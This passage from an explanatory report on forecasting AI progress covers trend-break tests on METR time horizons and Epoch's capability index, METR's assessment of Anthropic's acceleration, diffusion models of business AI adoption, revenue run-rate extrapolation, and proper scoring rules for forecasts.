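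A direct S-curve is better once a benchmark has half a dozen or more record scores spread between about 20% and 80%, all from comparable set-ups. It is also better when scores on the benchmark don't follow general ability, for example because companies train specifically for it. With enough data, a forecaster can run both methods and treat a large difference between the forecasts as a warning.

Neither method is much use once scores pass about 90% of the likely ceiling, because further changes in the score depend on a few hard or faulty questions. A forecaster would learn more from a harder test.

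## Deciding whether progress has changed speed

A forecaster who extends a trend has to decide whether its recent slope matches its older one. If it doesn't, the series has a trend break, and data from before the break bias the forecast towards the old pace. Claims of a break often begin when somebody fits a line to the last year or two and finds it steeper than the line through the whole series.

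### Where the line starts

The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 depend a lot on the starting year. The table uses each one to project a year ahead from the 320 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Confidence interval | 320 minutes after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 (older task suite) | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 37 hours |
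| Since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 92 hours |

The line since 2019 also includes every AI model since 2024, so its slope averages slower and faster stretches. The evidence of a change looks good from the first two intervals, which don't quite overlap, but it is weaker on the older task suite, where the interval since 2023 was 129 to 211 days and overlaps most of the interval since 2019.

A window can also start at a low point, which makes growth look faster. On the older task suite, the first GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the record rose slowly for the next year. Extending that value at the 196-day rate gives 67 minutes in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56. So in early 2025, the fast growth since 2024 could still have been a recovery from a slow 2023. But Opus 4.5 later scored 289 minutes, compared with 176 on the same line, and a recovery doesn't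 explain that difference.

METR suggested in March 2025 that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* says that this suggestion rested on only six data points and that the January release confirmed it. The confirmation is weaker than it seems, because the release's trend since 2024 includes some of the AI models that prompted the suggestion. A fairer test measures only later progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 113 days, or 3.7 months. This supports the faster pace, since METR could not have chosen its 2024 starting point to fit those later results.

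### Fitting a line with a bend

A piecewise line lets the data choose the date of the change:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*).

The last term is zero before the break date *τ*, so the slope is *b* before *τ* and *b* + *c* after it. The two parts meet at *τ*, so the line bends but doesn't jump. The forecaster picks a possible *τ*, fits the other three parameters by ordinary least squares, and repeats this for many dates. The forecaster then keeps the date whose fit has the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between the line and the points.

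Epoch AI did this for the ECI with data on 149 AI models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, where one side of the break would have too few points. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record rose by 8.3 points per year. Afterward it rose by 15.5 points per year, or 1.85 times as fast.

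A bent line nearly always fits better than a straight one, because it has two more parameters, *c* and *τ*. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for them:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*.

Here *n* is the number of points and *k* the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. With 17 points, each parameter adds ln 17, or about 2.8, to the BIC. A bend adds two parameters, so it has to reduce the RSS by at least 28% to lower the BIC. Epoch AI's figures imply that its bend reduced the RSS by about 42%. The BIC was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the bend if both were equally likely beforehand. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds only 2 per parameter, gave a ratio of 13.5 to 1.

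Epoch AI then resampled its data 2,000 times and refitted both lines. The bent line scored better in about 80% of the resamples on the BIC and 90% on the AIC. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support some acceleration much more strongly than a doubling, and they are consistent with a break in any of many months. Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth upward curve, so the result doesn't show that the pace changed suddenly.

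### Why a chosen break looks too certain

An ordinary significance test would be appropriate if Epoch AI had chosen April 2024 before seeing the data. If the trend were straight and the errors independent, adding a bend at a date fixed in advance would reduce the RSS by 42% in fewer than 1% of cases. But the search picked the date where a bend fit best, which depends on random scatter as well as any real change. Even in a series with no break, the best of 5,000 dates will produce a large reduction far more often than a single date will.

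An analyst who notices a bend on a chart and tests only that date has also searched for a break, but without recording the search. The software therefore counts three parameters instead of four, which makes the BIC for a series of 17 points 2.8 too low. Even with the fourth parameter included, the BIC may penalize the search too little, because it treats the break date like any other parameter. A safer method is to simulate many straight trends with the same dates and noise, find the best break in each, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. Resampling the real data doesn't work for this purpose, because most of the resampled series will also contain any accidental bend.

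Ho and colleagues measured how often such a search goes wrong. They simulated AI models and benchmarks, estimated abilities from the simulated scores, and fitted a piecewise line to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. When they simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

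Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration. With a false alarm rate of 38%, a detection raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### A bend or a second line

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis instead splits the same history into reasoning and non-reasoning AI models, with a line that rises by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and one that rises by 6 points a year for the rest. It counts every model released up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every model released after that as reasoning.

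When reasoning AI models first appear, on 12 September 2024, their line starts at 137.3, while the other line is at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

This jump may explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A piecewise line can't jump, so it has to bend upward early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. The best-fitting bend for data with a jump in September would therefore fall somewhere before September, even if nothing had changed in April, so the April date is a poor guide to what caused the acceleration.

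The choice between the two descriptions matters less for a forecast, because the recent slopes are similar, at 15.5 and 14 points a year. The reasoning line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The choice matters more if another new technique arrives, because a jump raises every later value by the same amount, while a change of slope adds more each year. The first AI model after the change isn't enough to tell which has happened.

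Forecasters had to decide whether AI progress had sped up when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's gain on the ECI into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. If that were the new pace, time horizons would be doubling every three weeks. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but its task suite had too few long tasks to confirm or rule out 87. A steady trend with uneven releases would also produce a single large gain now and then.

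### How soon an acceleration shows

In simulations by Ho and colleagues with moderate noise and all AI models speeding up, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all AI models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

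These short times come with the high rate of false alarms. A stricter rule is to wait until the new pace would carry the record outside the old trend's prediction interval. The last record in Epoch AI's September data is from 9 June 2026. If the pace had doubled that day, from 14 to 28 points a year, the new trend line would have crossed the upper limit of the 90% interval in mid-November, about five months later. If the pace had risen by only half, the crossing would have come later.

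Ho and colleagues also ran their method on the real data and found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. They required a ratio of 2, so this would not have counted as an acceleration. But data this noisy can't distinguish 1.95 from 2. Forecasters should report the ratio with its interval, because a yes-or-no answer depends too much on the threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly revised its trend for hacking and other cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Two more models then performed above both trends. Their results are a reason to doubt that 4.7 months is still right, but they could reflect a one-time jump rather than a faster trend, so they don't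 establish a new doubling time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim of a recent acceleration with the most evidence concerns a single company, Anthropic. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimates that the company's AI models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simpler statement that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

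METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is sensibly wider than that interval, which can't account for the chance that the index misrepresents ability. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the baseline may be too low, since growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.5.

Without the unreleased AI models, the estimate was 1.7. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. According to Zvi, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Both figures lie within METR's interval, so the data are too imprecise to show whether the pace has "doubled". Cotra, who works at METR, nonetheless read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

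The public ECI seems to show a different pattern, because Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line. Its data also allow a rough comparison between the overall frontier and Anthropic's models alone. The table gives the average rise in the record, in points a year. Both rows start from Claude 3 Opus, which set the overall record in February 2024, and are split at the latest record set by early October 2025.

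| Best score | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Any company | 14.8 | 18.2 | 14.4 |

Progress by Anthropic's AI models on the public index did speed up, by a factor of 1.7 if the window ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, or 1.4 if it includes the next two months, when no AI model in the data beat Fable 5's score. For the overall record, the factors are 1.2 and 1.0. These ratios are very uncertain because each rate depends on only two scores, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone extends about 3 points either way. They still show that one company's progress can speed up while the frontier advances at a steady rate.

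Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. In early October 2025, its best AI model was 3.4 points behind the leader, and in June 2026 Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of the previous record. The plateau after June may also appear only in public data. The three unreleased AI models finished training between July and October, and if they were better than Fable 5, Anthropic was still advancing during the plateau. But Anthropic may also have had better unreleased models before October 2025, so a fair comparison needs the unreleased models from both periods. According to The Indian Express, METR's data did include an unreleased model from 2022.

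A total can also speed up when none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 that Todd had data for. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share did. Similarly, progress at the frontier of AI ability can speed up when a company that improves faster than its rivals takes the lead, even if no company has changed speed.

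### What Anthropic redacted

METR's explanation for the acceleration is harder to check than the size of the acceleration. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster period began. METR had data on training methods, spending on AI agents and the work of individual researchers, and it interviewed about 15 key staff.

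METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* gives the company's reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a road map" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

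METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration under way. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data. But Scripps News mentions disagreements within the team, and outsiders can't tell which redacted findings were disputed.

The remaining public evidence includes informal polls, which are weak evidence. Staff using the best internal AI model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight. People answered the polls quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. The rise in benchmark scores is better evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up,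 although it can't show how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### Whether the scale creates the acceleration

All of these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress, but a ranking of AI models doesn't guarantee this. Any formula that keeps the models in the same order gives another possible scale, and a trend that bends on one scale can be straight on another. In Epoch AI's first analysis, the record stood at about 127 at the break in April 2024. If each point above 127 counted as only 0.54 points, the record would have risen at the same pace before and after the break, and the models' ranking would be the same.

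The ECI's formula gives some reason to reject such a scale. In the formula, one extra point of ability changes the log-odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same amount at every level. AI models need about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, so a benchmark like it covers enough of the scale to test this. If points above 127 represented less progress, scores on such a benchmark would rise more slowly per point once AI models passed that level. But the formula's S-shaped relation between ability and score is an assumption. If a benchmark has unusually few questions of medium difficulty, its scores don't follow that curve, and fitting the curve anyway distorts the scale.

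METR's time horizons, which use human working time instead, sped up too. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues cite a change from doubling every seven months to every four, a 75% acceleration. This is useful support for a speedup, but the flat region that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises, could also have bent this trend. On METR's older task suite, GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024 and o1 had one of 39 minutes that December, so AI models left the flat region in the year when the trend seemed to speed up. But the flat region can't account for all of the fast growth, because time horizons doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, starting at about an hour, well above that region.

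Some comparisons avoid the problem by using the dates when AI models pass the same level. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and no non-reasoning AI model in Epoch AI's data beat that until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that delay. The delay is good evidence that reasoning brought a jump, but it can't show that progress from 150 to 160 was faster than progress from 120 to 130, because any comparison between different parts of the scale depends on how the scale is spaced.

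The objection therefore matters most for statements such as "two years of progress in one". A forecaster predicting only next year's ECI can use the steeper recent slope without deciding whether ECI points measure equal progress. Using that forecast to predict something measured on another scale, such as how much research AI will automate, is riskier because the acceleration may not appear on that scale.

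## Forecasting adoption and revenue

Even if AI ability keeps to its trend, the number of firms that use AI and the amount they pay for it may not. METR can test an old AI model on new tasks, whereas nobody can ask last year's firms a new question. The share of firms that use AI can't exceed 100%, and it may level off well below that because some firms may never have a use for AI. Survey results vary with the sample and the wording. Privately held companies choose which figures to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them.

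Measured AI adoption depends heavily on who answers the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of US firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. At about the same time, a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives found that 78% of US firms used AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses in August 2026 found 86%, but all the respondents were alumni of the bank's programme for entrepreneurs, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). A forecast of AI adoption is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the survey.

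### The logistic and Bass curves

Diffusion curves describe how a new product spreads through a population. The simplest is the logistic curve, the S-curve already used for time horizons and test scores. Its growth at any moment is

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*(1 − *N*/*L*).

*N* is the number of users, and *L* is the ceiling, the number who will ever use the product. *k* is the growth rate while *N* is tiny compared with *L*. The term in brackets is the share of potential users who haven't adopted yet, so the growth rate falls as that share shrinks.

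In this equation, people adopt only because others already have, so a product with no users would never get any. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a version in 1969 that removes this problem:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*L*)(*L* − *N*).

The second bracket is the number of potential users who haven't adopted, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. The constant part of that rate, *p*, is the coefficient of innovation, which covers adoption due to advertising or people's own curiosity. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones. Suppose 1,000 firms could use a product, *p* is 0.02 a year and *q* is 0.4. Firms start adopting at a rate of 20 a year. Once 200 have adopted, the rate is 80 a year, of which imitation accounts for 64. If *p* is zero, the Bass curve becomes a logistic curve with *k* equal to *q*.

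Both equations assume that nobody stops using the product, which is more realistic for refrigerators than for AI subscriptions. The Census Bureau asks firms only about the previous two weeks, so firms that quit before then aren't counted as users. If a share *δ* of users quits each year and may come back later, a logistic curve levels off at *L* × (1 − *δ*/*k*) instead of *L*. With *k* at 0.4 and 10% of users quitting each year, adoption would level off at 75% of the firms that could use the product. A forecaster couldn't tell from that total whether the other firms have no use for AI or have tried it and stopped.

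### Why the ceiling is so hard to estimate

As with time horizons, early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, because the bracket in the logistic equation stays close to 1 while *N* is small. The data become more informative once growth starts to slow, but a small error can still change the estimated ceiling greatly. Suppose annual surveys find that 10% of firms use a product, then 14%. If the next survey finds 18%, the logistic curve through the three values has a ceiling of 28%. If it finds 19%, the ceiling is 61%. If it finds 20%, growth is slightly faster than exponential, and no logistic curve passes through all three values.

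Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined studies that fit diffusion curves with an unknown ceiling. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data, so the product appears to have almost finished spreading whenever the data end. The estimated coefficient of imitation also tends to fall as later observations come in. A forecaster with a short series therefore has reason to suspect that the fitted ceiling is too low and the fitted early growth too steep.

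Forecasters can't fix this by adding a standard correction to the ceiling. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the true curve is skewed. Measuring the parameters directly instead of fitting them would avoid the problem, but Arthur points out in *Comparing parameter estimation methods for service-based diffusion models* that this is impractical for a whole market. The ceiling usually has to come from outside the series, such as from a count of firms whose work AI could plausibly do.

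### ChatGPT's first billion users

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It reported 400 million in February of that year and 800 million in early October, so the number had doubled in about seven and a half months. In October, the target still looked within reach, because extending those two figures to the end of December gives about 950 million if growth is linear and 1.04 billion if it is exponential.

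Growth then slowed. In late February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million, when even the straight line implied 1.05 billion. ChatGPT didn't reach one billion until months after the deadline. OpenAI missed its target even though it had daily data that no outsider could see and controlled the product and its price. But a target isn't quite a forecast, because companies often set targets that they expect to be hard to reach. An outsider who uses one as a central estimate will therefore tend to be too high.

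The same figures show the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien studied. A logistic curve through the reports of 400, 800 and 900 million users levels off at about 950 million, only 5% above the last value. Someone who fitted it in February 2026 would have concluded that ChatGPT would never reach a billion users. It did, though later than the exponential predicted.

### Extending the Census survey to December 2027

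The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey publishes an estimate of firms' AI use every two weeks. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% at the end of July 2026. The table extrapolates from those two values using four curves, treating the values as eight months apart.

| Curve | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 24.9% | 33.7% | 83% |
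| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 24.8% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Straight line | 24.5% | 30.5% | 49% |
| Logistic, ceiling 30% | 24.0% | 27.3% | 30% |

All four curves pass exactly through both values, so goodness of fit is no basis for choosing between them. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 are within one percentage point of each other, so the actual figure for that date probably won't be enough to choose between them either. By the end of 2027, the forecasts range from about 27% to 34%.

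Measurement error affects the forecast about as much as the choice of curve does. The two starting values are rounded, so 18% could mean anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, and 22% anything from 21.5% to 22.5%. With the straight line, rounding means the forecast for the end of 2027 could be anywhere from 28% to 33%. Sampling error widens this range further.

Another survey wave in between doesn't help much. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026, while the four curves give 20.4% to 20.6% for that date. Adoption may have sped up after May, or one of the estimates may be slightly wrong. A straight line through the May and July values reaches 35% by the end of 2027, above all four forecasts in the table.

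Splitting firms by size gives more information than adding curves. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not rise significantly among smaller ones. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the largest category, 37% used AI. The national figure counts every firm equally, and most US firms are small. If use among small firms stays flat, the national share could level off early even while AI spreads to most large employers.

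The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives a forecast without fitting a curve. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. Firms' answers from November 2025 to January 2026 implied 22% adoption within six months. The survey showed 19.8% in early May and 22% at the end of July, so the plans were about right again, or slightly early. Two successes are a short record, but a forecaster could reasonably prefer firms' plans to a fitted curve for forecasts up to six months ahead.

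### What the change of question does to the series

The example starts in November 2025 because the Census Bureau changed its survey question then. The old question asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so many firms that used it for marketing or bookkeeping could truthfully say no. The new one asks about use "in any business function". EIG, a US policy research group, reports that 4.6% of firms said they used AI at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025 under the old question, and 17.3% in November 2025 under the new one.

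Joining these figures without a correction produces an increase of more than seven points in two months, most of which probably comes from the wording. The effect on a forecast depends on the curve and where the series starts.

| Data used | Growth per month | Exponential, end of 2027 | Straight line, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question only, November 2025 to July 2026 | 2.5% | 34% | 31% |
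| Spliced series from January 2024 | 5.2% | 52% | 32% |
| Spliced series from September 2025 | 8.2% | 84% | 42% |

With the old question alone, the share grew by about 4% a month, so the spliced series from January 2024 grows faster than either of its parts. The straight line from that date happens to be almost right because it spreads the jump over 31 months. A forecast can therefore be plausible even if the series was joined incorrectly.

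Correcting the old values also requires a guess. Multiplying them by 1.73 turns the 4.6% of early 2024 into 8%, while adding 7.3 points turns it into 11.9%. The exponential forecast for the end of 2027 is 38% with the first correction and 31% with the second. Choosing between them would require data from firms that answered both questions, much as linking two versions of a test requires AI models that took both. Poleg, who charts the series, leaves a visible gap where the question changed, which is the safest choice without such data.

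Data from the old question's last months also show how easily a forecaster can infer a ceiling that doesn't exist. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and described business adoption as flatlining. A diffusion curve fitted to those data would have had a ceiling only slightly above the latest values. Over the next eight months, the share of firms using AI by the new definition rose by more than a fifth. The two measures differ in wording and weighting, so the later rise doesn't prove the November estimate wrong, but it is strong evidence that firms had not stopped adopting AI.

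### Run rate and booked revenue

Revenue is not capped by population, because existing customers can spend more. It can be defined in several ways. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees.

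Run rate and booked revenue differ widely for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives its booked revenue for that year as $4.59 billion. The run rate was also far below the following year's revenue, because it leaves out later growth. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

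Anthropic's stock-market filing also warns that the run rate can swing with holidays, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that it may include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers account for 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Companies also choose when to publish these figures. Willison (2026) lists run rates that Anthropic included in announcements of funding and partnerships, when a company has reason to publish a good number. If a company publishes a figure at every milestone, a slowdown leaves a gap in the series, and a curve fitted to the published points misses it. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 left third-quarter revenue blank. The company added the figure a week later, and it showed slower growth.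 National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* says the company may not have finished its accounts, and does not suggest that it was hiding bad results. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to report every quarter, whatever the result.

### What constant growth would have predicted

The simplest revenue forecast assumes that the growth factor stays the same. The table shows forecasts of Anthropic's run rate for 31 October 2026, made this way at five dates. The figures up to May come from Willison and from *meet the father of claude*, an overview by the investment firm InterCapital. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributes the September figure to Anthropic, while Ehsan presents it as a calculation.

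| Forecast origin | Run rate | Growth measured over | Growth per month | Forecast for 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 2024 | 23% | $88 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 2025 | 20% | $56 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | since end of 2025 | 46% | $410 billion |
| Mid-May 2026 | $47 billion | since end of 2025 | 45% | $370 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | since mid-May | 10% | $78 billion |
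| Outcome | $81 billion | | | |

The forecast from the end of 2024 was only about 9% too high, although it was for a date 22 months ahead. That accuracy was partly luck, because it was almost 30% too high for the end of 2025, before the surge in early 2026 brought the true figure closer to the forecast. The forecasts from April and May used newer data and were about five times too high.

A forecaster in spring could not easily have dismissed the surge as one odd measurement, because several figures in a row lay on the steeper path. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reported more than $19 billion in early March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. InterCapital quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter alone, but the run rate only about tripled in that quarter.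 Tripling four times gives a factor of 81, so the 80 must be the quarter's growth extrapolated to a full year.

Booked revenue shows the same surge and slowdown. Subtracting the totals in the filings from one another gives the quarterly figures.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Forecast from previous quarter's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
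| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | – |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | $3.0 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $10.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $28.2 billion |

The constant-growth forecast was 36% too low, then 5% too low, then 66% too high. Anthropic's own projection for April to June was also $10.9 billion, as The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a month before the quarter ended. Although most of the quarter's sales had already been made, the company's projection was no more accurate than one made by multiplying two older numbers.

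These errors compound because the forecaster applies the wrong growth factor again in every period. If the forecast assumes a factor of *ĝ* per period and the true factor is *g*, then after *n* periods the forecast is wrong by a factor of

(*ĝ*/*g*)^*n*.

From mid-May to the end of October, Anthropic's run rate grew by about 10% a month, while the forecast assumed 45%. After one month, the forecast would have been 1.3 times the actual figure, which could be mistaken for noise, but after five and a half months it was 4.6 times the actual figure.

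Revenue also depends on prices and product releases, so its growth can slow while use keeps rising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from AI models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A revenue forecast for a year ahead therefore depends largely on sales of products that don't exist yet.

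Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply, and a forecaster can account for this with a damped trend. Starting from $81 billion, steady growth of 10% a month gives about $250 billion after a year, and steady growth at October's rate of 14% gives $390 billion. If growth starts at 10% but each month's rate is a tenth lower than the last, the result is about $160 billion. A forecaster can't tell from a single company's data how fast its growth will fade, and so has to state an assumed rate of fading and show how the result changes with it.

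## Scoring published forecasts against outcomes

A forecast that Anthropic's revenue will reach $250 billion in a year is too vague to score, because it could refer to the run rate or to booked revenue. A scorable forecast has a dated record that the forecaster can't change later, a named source for the outcome, and a resolution rule, set in advance, for how that source's figure will settle the question.

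A dispute over *AI 2027* shows why forecasts need a precise scoring rule. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found scores of 82% and 62% in late September and called the predictions about a month late. A commenter replied that the 82% depended on running many attempts in parallel, and that the 62% came from a revised test, OSWorld-Verified. The revision had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% but lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%, so no single conversion factor could make scores on the two versions comparable. Commenters also disagreed about whether an August deadline meant the beginning or the end of the month. Specifying the test version, number of attempts and last day in the forecast would have prevented most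 of this argument.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

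*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Reporting the honest probability therefore gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The absolute difference between *p* and *o* is not proper, because it encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an average difference of 0.42 after reporting 70%, but only 0.30 after reporting 100%.

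Hit rates have a similar weakness. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and published the results, which were 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is unusual and useful. But the 48% hit rate is hard to judge without stated probabilities, because the same rate could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones.

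Forecasts of quantities often come as percentiles. If *x* is the forecast for percentile *τ* and *y* is the outcome, the quantile loss is

*τ*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is above *x*, and (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if it is below.

For an 80th-percentile forecast, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.8 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.2. A forecaster minimizes the expected loss by giving the value they think the outcome has a 20% chance of exceeding, which is their 80th percentile.

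The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a full distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*.

The bracketed 1 equals one if the outcome is at most *x* and zero otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the outcome be at most *x*?" It also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all percentiles. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

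Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. Across many questions, about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain it. Coverage is a good check for overconfidence, but it isn't a proper score, because a forecaster could reach 80% by giving extremely wide intervals on four out of every five questions and very narrow ones on the rest.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

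On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 15 hours at the 20th percentile, 24 at the median and 40 at the 80th. The table gives the quantile loss, in doublings, for five possible outcomes. Totals come from unrounded values. The last column gives the total for an invented forecast of 20, 43 and 92 hours at the same percentiles.

| Outcome | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Cotra's total | Rival's total |
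|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
| 24 hours | 0.14 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
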